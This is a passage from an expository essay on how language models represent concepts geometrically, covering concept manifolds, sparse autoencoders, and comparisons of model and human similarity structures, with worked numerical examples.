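Researchers could compare these descriptions by hiding one vector and predicting it from the rest. If the points are close together on a smooth curve, the midpoint between a vector's two neighbours should be a good guess. Suppose instead that vectors are scattered around an average at a typical distance of 1, and that neighbours have a correlation of 0.2, which would account for Anderson's zigzag. The midpoint would then be a worse guess than the overall average, with an average squared error of 1.12 rather than 1. Zhou and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone could run the same test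 on their sentences.

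## Concept domains as curves and surfaces inside models

Zhou and colleagues assume a single space for everything a person can think. Modell and colleagues instead give each feature, such as colour, year or date, its own metric space. The second approach is easier to test, because a researcher can write down the points of a colour space and the distances between them before looking at a model.

### From directions to shapes

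Their theory extends the older linear representation hypothesis. On this view, each concept corresponds to one direction in activation space, and a text's vector is a weighted sum of the directions for the few concepts present in it. If French text has the direction (1, 0, 0) and sport has (0, 1, 0), a French football report might have the vector (3, 2, 0). In 2024, Kiho Park and colleagues gave a stricter definition, which requires that moving a vector along a concept's direction make the model more likely to express that concept without changing the probabilities of unrelated concepts.

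One direction is enough for a concept that is either present or absent, such as "written in French". Colour needs more, since a larger amount of colour doesn't turn red into blue. Modell and colleagues therefore write the vector of a text x as

Ψ(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f(x),

where the sum runs over the features present in the text. The number ρ_f(x) is the strength of feature f, and v_f(x) is a vector of length 1 that gives its value. For colour, ρ says how strongly colour is present and v says which colour it is. If v is the same for every text, the feature is a single direction, as in the older hypothesis.

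Their map φ from values to directions is continuous and one-to-one, but it is a homeomorphism only if its inverse is continuous too. They guarantee this by assuming that the set of values is compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and includes all its limit points. Without compactness, the inverse can jump. Suppose we wrap the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1 once around a circle. The map is continuous, and no two numbers land on the same point, but 0 and 0.999 land next to each other, so the inverse jumps. This can happen because 1 is missing from the set. If we include 1, it lands on the same point as 0, and the map is no longer one-to-one.

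On a compact set, values z₁, z₂, … can't stay away from z while their directions approach the direction of z. Suppose they did. By compactness, a subsequence converges to a value z′ different from z. By continuity, the directions of that subsequence approach the direction of z′ as well. So z and z′ have the same direction, which contradicts the assumption that φ is one-to-one. The inverse is therefore continuous, and φ is a homeomorphism.

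### Why path lengths match

A homeomorphism need not preserve distances, so Modell and colleagues add an assumption about cosine similarity. For any two values z and z′ that are close enough together,

cosine between φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d(z, z′)²),

where d is the distance between the values and g is a function with a continuous second derivative and a negative slope at zero. From this they prove that any path of finite length among the values has a matching path among the directions, with

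length among directions = √(−2g′(0)) × length among values.

The proof uses the fact that the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. A direction has a cosine of 1 with itself, so g(0) = 1, and for a short step d the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d². The squared distance between the two directions is then about −2g′(0)d², so the distance is about √(−2g′(0)) times d. The error in this approximation is at most proportional to d². Dividing a path of length L into n equal steps gives a total error at most proportional to n(L/n)² = L²/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

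For example, if the times of day are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, one hour is an angle of 2π/24, or 0.262. Times d hours apart have a cosine of cos(0.262d), which is about 1 − 0.0343d² for small d, so g′(0) = −0.0343 and the constant is √0.0686 = 0.262. The path from midnight to 6:00 should then have a length of 6 × 0.262 = 1.571, a quarter of the circumference. The total length of straight steps between the two points approaches this value as the steps get shorter: 1.414 for one step of six hours, 1.531 for two steps of three hours, 1.566 for six steps of one hour, and 1.5705 for 24 steps of 15 minutes.

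The theorem is more useful when the circle bends into further dimensions. For example, if the time at angle θ has the direction (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)/√2, midnight has a cosine similarity of −0.5 with 6:00 and 0 with noon. Noon therefore looks closer to midnight than 6:00 does when the directions are compared directly, but it is twice as far away along the curve.

The theory can describe a continuous domain, but it can't show that a domain is continuous, because discrete features also fit its assumptions. For discrete features, the theorem is trivial. If "close enough" means within 1/2, each weekday is compared only with itself, so the cosine assumption doesn't rule out any arrangement of the seven days. No path leads from one day to another either, so the theorem just equates zero with zero.

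### Colours, years and dates

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours, dates and the years from 1900 to 1999. For the colours and dates, they gave phrases such as "1st January" and sentences that named a colour to an OpenAI embedding model. For the years, they used vectors from the seventh layer of the smallest GPT-2. The colours and dates each formed a rough loop, with the colours in order of hue, and the years formed a winding curve.

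To measure distance along a shape, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and took the shortest route through the links. The years were almost perfectly in order, with rank correlations of 0.97 and above 0.99 on two standard measures. But recent years were too far apart, so the distances did not match the actual gaps in years.

The researchers then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), because GPT-2 came out in 2019. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is 5.8 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.99. For dates, the circular distance chosen at the start gave a correlation of 0.97. The researchers considered a match for colours only weakly plausible.

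They chose the logarithm after plain distance failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks. For any curve that puts the years in order, we can get a perfect match by defining the distance between two years as the length of the curve between them. The logarithm is much less flexible, because it has only one adjustable number, which they tied to the model's release. A newer model would be a fair test. For one released in 2025, log(2025 − year) predicts that the step from 1998 to 1999 is only 4.7 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

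These results also depend on how the researchers prepared the data. For colours and dates, the distances matched only after they had kept the few dimensions with the most variation, and the dimensions they dropped often had a clear structure of their own. They also removed colours with low saturation, which helps to produce a ring because greys belong in the middle of a ring of hues. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that colours in Llama-3.1-8B lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a second dimension.

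### Rings from word counts

A model could acquire these shapes without having any notion of time or colour. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to how often words occur near each other. They start from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector. For words i and j, they compare the actual rate of co-occurrence P_ij with the rate P_i P_j expected by chance:

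M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)).

The coordinates of the words come from this table's leading eigenvectors, which are its strongest patterns. Karkada and colleagues found that the value of M for two months depends mainly on the time between them, so January and March have about the same value as June and August. They proved that the eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves puts the months on a circle, and faster waves add ripples.

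Suppose, for example, that M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. After we subtract the average vector, the coordinates are:

| Season | Slow wave | Its partner | Fast wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Autumn | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

The first two columns place the seasons around a ring, and the last makes the ring ripple. Four words are enough to produce this shape, so a ring of months or weekdays is not evidence that a model represents anything between one month or weekday and the next.

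Another of their experiments gives more support to a continuum. They deleted every co-occurrence of two months from a table of 25,000 words from Wikipedia, leaving out May because it has other meanings. The months still formed a ring in the right order because other words supplied the missing information. "Ski", for instance, appears more often with December than with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but number words were not. They explain this by giving each seasonal word its own position in a continuous year. A word such as "Halloween" could then lie between October and November, although the months themselves are discrete.

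Whether the resulting curve is smooth depends on how many waves the vectors include. Karkada and colleagues found that M falls roughly exponentially with time, as e^(−d/σ). In that case wave number n has an amplitude of

a_n = √(2σ/(1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn.

Each wave adds a_n²k_n² to the squared speed of the curve, and this amount approaches 2/σ for fast waves. A curve with a few waves is smooth, but its speed grows without limit as we add more. With all the waves included, the curve is continuous but has no velocity anywhere. Shepard's exponential law led to the same problem for human similarity. The full curve would also violate the cosine assumption of Modell and colleagues, which requires similarity to have a rounded peak.

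The predicted shapes closely match those formed by large language models' vectors for months, historical years and the locations of US states. But the theory covers only methods that give each word one vector. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the ring of months becomes rounder from layer to layer, and word counts alone don't explain this change.

### Counting the characters in a line

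Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives the clearest account of what a model does with such a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters since the last break and work out whether the next word will fit.

The researchers averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of the variation among them. They argue that this curve is a good compromise between giving each count its own perpendicular direction, which would take 150 dimensions, and putting all the counts on a straight line, which would leave neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart.

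The twisting also helps the model detect the end of a line. A second curve represents the line's width, and an attention mechanism rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is therefore strongest just before the line is full. This wouldn't work in a single dimension, where a linear operation can only stretch or shift. When the researchers swapped in the average vector for a different count, the model's line breaks changed accordingly, which shows that the curve affects where the model breaks lines. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) reports that in a small model, a similar curve appeared at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the curve didn't harm performance early in training, but did increasing harm later.

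However, character counts are whole numbers, so no count lies between 41 and 42. Points between the averages may still be useful, because the model's count is only approximate. Classifiers that read the count from its vectors were typically off by about five characters. A vector between two averages might therefore represent uncertainty about the count, much as a listener's hand can be between the candle and the candy without pointing to a third object.

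### Tokens that don't fit a manifold

Researchers often call these curves manifolds, but Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests statistically whether token embeddings lie on a manifold. On a manifold with D dimensions, the number of points within a short distance r of a given point grows as r^D, so doubling r doubles the number on a line and quadruples it on a surface. Plotting the logarithm of the number against the logarithm of r gives a straight line with slope D. The test looks for a significant change of slope around each token.

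The test rejected a manifold around 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 54 of Pythia 6.9B's 50,254. Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B share a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens, and the test rejected a manifold around 33 of them for Llemma and 40 for Mistral. That is only about one token in a thousand, but a manifold must look flat near every point, so one real exception is enough to show that the full set of tokens doesn't lie on one. The test can't confirm that the other tokens lie on a manifold. Their estimated dimensions vary widely, which suggests that they don't lie on a single manifold. For Mistral, the middle half of the estimates at short distances runs from 9 to 220.

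A finite vocabulary is a set of isolated points, so the test checks whether they look like a sample from a gently curved manifold. A rejection could mean a sharp bend rather than a break. Robinson and colleagues also had to judge from plots how much bending to allow.

The test used input embeddings, which give each token a single vector for all its meanings. "Wins" can be a noun, a verb or the start of "winsome", and several of the rejected tokens are ambiguous in this way. Many others are fragments with little meaning of their own. Later layers can use context to separate a token's meanings. Modell and colleagues also looked at one domain in isolation at a time. Dates can therefore form a neat ring even if the vocabulary as a whole is irregular.

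Their own formula implies that the whole activation space is not a manifold. Texts in which only colour is present can vary in two ways, the hue and how strongly it is present. If a date is also present, they can vary in four, because the date and its strength can change too. Where the strength of the date falls to zero, the dimension drops from four to two. Such irregular points are therefore evidence against one smooth space for all concepts, but not against a separate curve for each domain.

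Robinson and colleagues argue that context can't reliably remove the irregularities. They reason that if single tokens don't form a manifold, sequences of n tokens and sequences of n + 1 tokens can't both form one. Their proof assumes that if the product of a manifold and another space is a manifold, the other space must be one too. This is false in general, as the topologist R. H. Bing showed with a counterexample in 1959, but it holds for simple irregularities such as two surfaces that touch at a point. A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only sequences of input embeddings, not the vectors the model computes from them. Robinson and colleagues also give conditions under which irregularities would reach the output of a typical transformer. By their stricter estimates, Mistral and Pythia meet these conditions, but GPT-2 and Llemma don't.

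### Polytopes from nonsense words

Mammals, birds and fish have no natural order, so a curve wouldn't suit them. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent each kind by a vector and the whole category by the polytope, or flat-sided shape, with these vectors as its corners, so three kinds of animal make a triangle. They also derive that, in a hierarchy, the vector for a broad concept is perpendicular to the difference between a narrower concept and the broad one. If animal is (1, 0) and bird is (1, 1), the difference is (0, 1). Changing the second number can then turn a bird into a fish without making it any less of an animal. They tested the theory in Gemma and LLaMA-3 on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

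Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), found the same patterns where there should be none: categories made of random objects also formed polytopes with perpendicular differences, and real animal categories did too when the researchers replaced the model's vectors with random, untrained ones. Joy and sadness were also perpendicular, although they are opposites.

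Golechha and colleagues attribute these results to whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, and to the high dimension of the space. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, two random vectors have a typical cosine of only 0.02, so they are nearly perpendicular. Suppose "spoon", "Tuesday" and "jealousy" have perpendicular vectors of length 1. With those vectors as axes, their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and "spoon" minus the average is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is perpendicular to the average. "Spoon" therefore passes the test for belonging to a category made up of three unrelated words. Unrelated words also form polytopes, since any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle.

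In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used a more demanding test. They found that words close together in WordNet's tree occur together more often, and worked out what geometry this should produce. For example, we can reuse the numbers from the seasons but set M to 0.4 for flower and tree and for bird and fish, and to 0.1 for every other pair. Apart from the average, the strongest pattern now separates plants from animals, and the weaker ones separate flower from tree and bird from fish, so the words form branches instead of a ring.

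In both word2vec and Gemma, real words followed the predicted splits much better than shuffled ones. High dimension alone can't explain this difference, because it would affect shuffled words equally. Nava and Wyart also found that concepts pass the perpendicularity test with their true parent category and fail it with a random one. This second result doesn't rule out high dimension as the explanation, because a concept such as "spoon" would also fail with a random category it doesn't belong to.

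### Concepts as combinations of attributes

A polytope represents a category by its members but doesn't show what they have in common. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) builds categories from attributes such as "can fly" and "hunts". Each attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ, and a thing has the attribute if its vector v satisfies v · d ≥ τ. Each attribute therefore divides the space into two half-spaces. Birds of prey lie where the half-spaces for "can fly" and "hunts" overlap. Such overlaps are convex, like Gärdenfors's regions.

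Concepts defined this way form a lattice, in which any two have a most specific concept that covers both and a most general one that falls under both. Xiong proves that a model's vectors produce such a lattice, but random vectors would too, because any table of things and yes-or-no attributes produces one. Evidence about the model's concepts therefore has to come from checking whether the directions pick out the right things.

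Gemma-7B scored 83% for attributes of animals and 71% for attributes of events on a measure that combines precision and recall, while random directions scored between 45% and 48%. The geometry also identified which concepts fall under broader ones, with a best score of 77%. GPT-4o supplied both the attributes and the correct answers, so the attribute scores partly measure agreement between two language models. Still, they suggest that a continuous space can represent much of the information in a list of yes-or-no attributes, at least for concrete things.

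### What sparse autoencoders recover

Much of this research relies on sparse autoencoders, including the study of years in GPT-2. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ Σ zᵢ Dᵢ,

where most of the weights zᵢ are zero and none is negative. The design comes from the linear representation hypothesis, so it isn't obvious what the method does with a curve.

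A dictionary of directions can represent a ring in more than one way. If the directions are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the point at 30 degrees is 0.87 times the first direction plus 0.5 times the second. A dictionary with twelve directions, 30 degrees apart, needs only one of them for the same point. Both representations are exact, but in the larger dictionary each direction responds to a small part of the ring and looks like a separate concept.

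Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B to see whether the same small group of directions would cover a whole curve, which would be ideal. The autoencoders spread each curve over many overlapping and partly redundant directions, far more than the number of dimensions it occupies. The result was tidier for character counts, where Gurnee and colleagues found that ten directions covered the curve, usually with two active at a time, and reproduced it with slight kinks. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found directions with similar peaks in openly available models, but their automatically generated labels often did not reflect their role in counting.

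Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few directions at once, so when one splits a curve into pieces, that is not evidence that the model itself works with discrete concepts. To recover the curves, Bhalla and colleagues grouped directions that are active together, or that suppress each other, more than their overall frequencies would predict. They found known domains such as temperature and colour, and one they had not been looking for, the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

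The directions for years are the hardest to fit into a single timeline. Most of the autoencoders learned some directions that respond to the last digit, so they become active every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. The years 1947 and 1957 share a last-digit direction, even though 1947 is much closer to 1948 on a timeline. At least part of the model's representation of a year therefore seems to combine a decade with a last digit, as the written number does.

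## Comparing the concept spaces of people and models

The studies of colours, years and dates compared a model's geometry with a distance that researchers had chosen, such as the number of days between two dates. To claim that a model mirrors human thought, researchers also have to compare it with people, which requires a rule for when a point in the model's space and a point in a person's space stand for the same concept. They can't match points by their coordinates, because a model may use 4,096 numbers for each token, nobody knows how many dimensions a person's concepts have, and there is no reason to pair the model's first number with any particular dimension in the person.

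### Is your Nebraska near mine?

The philosopher Paul Churchland has argued since the late 1980s that a concept is a position in a space of neural activity. On his view, two people can understand each other if their concepts lie close together, even if they are not identical.

Fodor and Lepore's *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) restated their objection, first raised in 1992, that calling two concepts "close together" only makes sense if they are in the same space. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that my space lacks. If my concept is at (3, 5) and yours is at (3, 5, 9), the distance between them depends on the third coordinate we choose for mine. They are 9 apart if we choose 0, but at the same point if we choose 9.

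They also doubted that similarity would be enough even if someone could define it. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is true in only one of the two cases.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing spaces by the distances between their points instead of the points' positions. On their account, a point in one space represents the same thing as a point in another if each has the same pattern of distances to the other points in its own space. The spaces therefore don't need to have the same dimensions, or even the same number of them.

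Laakso and Cottrell trained small neural networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, then compared the distances between samples in each network's middle layer. Some networks received measurements of the light from each sample, in one of three codings. Others received only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour. Among networks with the same coding, the distances had correlations above 0.87. Across the three codings of the light, the correlations were above 0.8, but the codings themselves already had fairly similar distances. The list numbers were a harder test, and the networks that received them agreed less with the others. In a second experiment, that agreement fell to about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. So networks can learn the same categories without arranging the colours in the same way.

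Fodor and Lepore replied that this compares brain states, not meanings. A dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, while a dimension of a semantic space is a property such as hardness. They imagined two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but the second also thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet their concepts of a rock hardly seem similar.

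This example works against Churchland's suggestion that a smaller space can sit inside a larger one. It is less of a problem for comparing distances. If rock and brick are 1 apart on the shared dimensions, and the second person places rocks 8 higher than bricks on animacy, the distance between them grows to √(1 + 64), or about 8.1, so comparing distances would reveal that the two people's spaces differ. A more serious problem is that a table of distances doesn't show what its points represent. A network that sorts smells could have the same table as one that sorts colours. Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to compare only because they knew which sample had produced each one.

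### Two tables of distances

Neuroscientists now call this kind of comparison representational similarity analysis. Suppose we want to compare one person's concepts of four instruments with a model's. We ask the person to rate how dissimilar each pair is, from 0 to 10. For the model, we take a vector for each instrument and compute 1 minus the cosine for each pair. Then we rank the pairs in each list:

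| Pair | Person | Rank | Model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violin–guitar | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| trumpet–drum | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| violin–trumpet | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 4 |
| guitar–trumpet | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| guitar–drum | 7 | 5 | 0.8 | 6 |
| violin–drum | 8 | 6 | 0.7 | 5 |

The last step is to correlate the ranks. With N pairs and a difference of δ between the two ranks of a pair, the rank correlation is

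ρ = 1 − 6 Σδ² / (N(N² − 1)).

Four pairs differ by one rank, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Unlike multidimensional scaling, the method doesn't draw a map.

The distances in two concept spaces can be highly correlated even when some of the concepts don't match. Here the correlation is 0.89, but the two lists agree perfectly if we swap "violin" and "guitar" in the model's column. Judged by distances alone, the person's violin corresponds to the model's guitar. The correlation is high despite this mismatch because most of the agreement comes from the broad contrast between strings and the other two instruments.

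When concepts are arranged symmetrically, even perfect agreement between a person's distances and a model's doesn't determine which concept matches which. If the seven weekdays are equally spaced around a ring, seven rotations and seven reflections leave every distance unchanged, so a person's Monday could match any day in the model. If the person and the model both place Saturday and Sunday slightly closer together, only two matches remain, the correct one and one that swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday, and Thursday with Tuesday.

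Different processes can also produce similar tables. If every red object in a test is round and every blue one is square, a system that responds to colour will produce the same table as one that responds to shape. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that the method can therefore lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism, particularly when they compare vision in primates and neural networks.

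### Matching colours without their names

Another approach is to hide the labels and look for the match that makes the distances agree best. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment does this by minimising

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl,

where D and D′ are the two tables of distances and Γ_ik is the weight the match gives to pairing item i in one table with item k in the other. For the instruments, a one-to-one match sets four of the weights to 1/4 and the rest to 0. If we divide the person's ratings by 10, the correct match costs 0.005. The match that exchanges violin and guitar costs 0, so the method would choose it.

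Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) applied the method to 93 colours in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. Ninety-three items can be matched one-to-one in more than 10¹⁴⁴ ways, compared with 24 for four items. The researchers ran the search 500 times and kept the match for which the two sets of distances differed least. They had similarity ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, giving each colour as a hex code, the six characters that specify a colour on a web page. They also computed distances in RGB, the system behind those codes, and in LAB, another name for the CIELAB space used to study colour terms. The table compares each set of distances with those of people with typical vision.

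| Source of distances | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Chance is about 1%. GPT-4 and LAB have similar correlations, yet GPT-4 matched 85 colours and LAB only four.

A difference in scale can't explain LAB's failure. If one table is an increasing function of the other, as it would be if people only compressed large differences, no match scores better than the correct one. The kind of error probably matters more. Each colour has 92 distances, so random errors tend to cancel out, but a systematic distortion can favour the wrong match. The search may also have missed a better match, since the method isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

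This is some of the best evidence that a model and people arrange a domain in the same way. But it concerns GPT-4's answers, not its internal vectors, which the researchers couldn't access. GPT-4 may also have learned from text how people judge colours, in which case it could reproduce their judgements without computing anything like their colour space. Colour spaces also differ between people, and GPT-4's ratings matched those of people with typical vision far better than colour-blind people's ratings did.

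### Concepts inferred from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, did use internal vectors and covered a much wider range of concepts. They gave LLaMA3-70B a few examples, each with a description, an arrow and a word, followed by a new description and an arrow. If the new description was "Earth's natural satellite", the model should continue with "moon". They took the vector at the final arrow as the model's concept, which avoids the problem that a word such as "bat" has several meanings.

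The model produced the right word for 80% of descriptions of everyday objects when given one example, and for 89% when given 24. When its only example paired a description with a nonsense label, the model repeated that label when asked about the same description. As correct examples of other concepts were added, it shifted to the right word, so it wasn't just copying.

In a representational similarity analysis, the arrangement of concepts after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the arrangement after 120 examples, and 24 examples raised this to 0.97. The vectors were also compared with several kinds of human data. FastText, in the last column, is a method similar to word2vec.

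| Human data | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings for 999 word pairs (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out of three objects (accuracy) | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Sorting 962 objects into 23 categories (accuracy) | 90.6% | 77.9% |

The odd-one-out score is better than it looks, because people disagree with one another, which limits any method to about 67.7%. Guessing gives 33.3%, so the model achieved 56% of the possible improvement over chance, which still leaves a large gap.

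The vectors also captured properties that vary by degree. To predict how people rate the size of animals, the researchers subtracted the vector for an ant from the vector for a whale and measured how far each animal's vector lay in that direction. They did the same for 52 combinations of a category and a property, and the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. The correlation was weakest for the age of clothing.

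The model's odd-one-out choices were worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. GPT-4 succeeded on colours when it was given hex codes, which specify the colour, but here the model had to infer an object's colour and give it as much weight as people did when they saw a picture. There was a similar gap in brain scans of three people looking at the objects, where a space built from human judgements explained activity in early visual areas that the model's vectors did not.

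Xu and colleagues conclude that predicting text alone can produce human-like concepts, but caution that a model may not use these vectors when it writes. Their results give some support to methods such as VECTOR, which used distances from language models to trace people's Cinderella stories. But good agreement between people and models about everyday objects doesn't show that the distances between stages of a story are right.

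### When context moves a concept

Xu and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of concepts was stable across contexts, but every context was a list of definitions, so the stability may reflect the shared format. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) varied the context more. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into five others that directed attention to, for example, the word's sensory properties or a typical situation involving it. A word's displacement is the change in its vector from the neutral prompt to one of the others.

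The most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variation among the words' displacements, so a context did not shift all the words equally, which would have left the distances between them unchanged. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, and abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones.

Hu and colleagues found that models were similar both in how they arranged concepts and in how context displaced them. To predict how a word would move in Llama, they averaged the movements of other words in Llama, giving more weight to words that moved like it in Qwen, a different model. These predictions were clearly better than predictions made with shuffled weights.

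They suggest that this explains how concepts can be both stable and flexible, because the relations among concepts stay consistent while context moves each one. But they measured consistency between models. Within one model, moving concepts differently changes the distances between them, unless the movements together amount to a rotation or a reflection.

Suppose the concepts "piano", "violin" and "wardrobe" are points on a plane, at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3). "Piano" is closer to "violin". If a prompt about moving house shifts only "piano", to (0, 2), it becomes closer to "wardrobe", at a distance of 1, than to "violin", at about 2.8. The plane hasn't changed, so one fixed space can accommodate the shift if "piano" has a set of points, one for each context. A single point for "piano" or a single table of distances can't represent both contexts.

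This fits Tversky's finding that people's judgements about Austria depend on which other countries are on the list. It also complicates the idea that thinking is movement between concepts. A person who turns from thinking about a piano's sound to thinking about its weight, or from hunting birds to keeping them as pets, moves through the space but keeps the same concept. The study doesn't establish that people's concepts move as the models' do, since its only human data were ratings of how concrete words are.

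### Do different models converge?

More capable models agreed more closely with one another. The similarity of a model's displacements to those in Qwen2.5-32B correlated at 0.78 with its score on a test of general knowledge. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and colleagues had proposed an explanation for such patterns, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that neural networks with different data, tasks and designs converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond to pictures and text in the hypothesis.

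One study compared language models with vision models using captioned pictures. For each picture, it found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption. If three of the ten captions belonged to pictures among the ten, the overlap was 0.3. More capable language models had more overlap with vision models.

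Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when there is nothing to find. One of these, centred kernel alignment, first subtracts the average vector and records the inner product of every pair of items in a table, K for one model and L for the other. The score is then

Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² Σ L_ij²).

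For n items whose vectors consist of d unrelated random numbers in each model, this score is about d/(n + d), which is 0.5 when d equals n and 0.8 when d is four times n. Deeper models have a further advantage because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and more layers give more chances of a high score.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions 200 times and found a threshold that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded. They then rescaled the real score so that this threshold became 0. With a threshold of 0.80, for example, a score of 0.85 becomes 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its kernel alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly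 agree about which items are neighbours, but not about distances.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) questioned even this. Neighbour overlap dropped as the number of pictures grew, and recent language models no longer improved on earlier ones. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of the drop to the measure. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 pictures but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, which is a much finer test. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

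Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for the best pair of layers can remove a real trend. When they compared models at a fixed layer, larger language models still had higher corrected kernel alignment, so they consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges.

Part of the dispute about newer models may come from poor captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues if captions are clean and informative, although vision and language models still agree much less with each other than two vision models or two language models do. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found that no linear map aligns image and text vectors. They attribute this to the different information in pictures and text, and expect the mismatch to persist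 in models of any size.

The evidence thus favours a limited form of convergence, in which better models agree more about broad neighbourhoods, but it doesn't show that the models are converging on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what a representation is about, shared structure could reflect spurious correlations. Fodor and Lepore raised a similar objection to Churchland.

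### Agreement without a continuum

Models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. If two models' distances have a correlation of 0.9, and the first model's distances have a correlation of 0.6 with human judgements, the second's correlation with those judgements can be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. Language models also learn from much the same text, so they can share errors that people don't make. The Platonic hypothesis predicts agreement with people only to the extent that human concepts capture the same statistics of the world.

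Neither kind of agreement is evidence that concepts form a continuum. A person and a model could have identical distances among the seven weekdays even if neither has any concept between Monday and Tuesday. Brown and Farivar argue in *The topology of representational geometry* that comparing distances can also miss the overall shape of a space. Suppose a person arranges the months evenly around a circle, while a model places them 25 degrees apart along an arc of the same circle. December and January are neighbours for the person, but in the model they are three times as far apart as other successive months. The two sets of distances still have a correlation of 0.91, although only the person's arrangement closes into a ring.

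Continuity also depends on what happens at very small distances, where there is the least evidence of agreement. Vision and language models agree more about the nearest 1% of pictures than about the nearest 0.01%, and the studies of people used objects that are easy to tell apart. Colour would allow a finer test, since hex codes distinguish 16.7 million colours. Researchers could take two neighbouring colours that GPT-4 and people both place correctly, add the shade halfway between them, and check whether GPT-4 and people both place it between the two. They could repeat this with closer pairs until people can no longer see a difference.

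## What happens when a model's vectors are varied continuously

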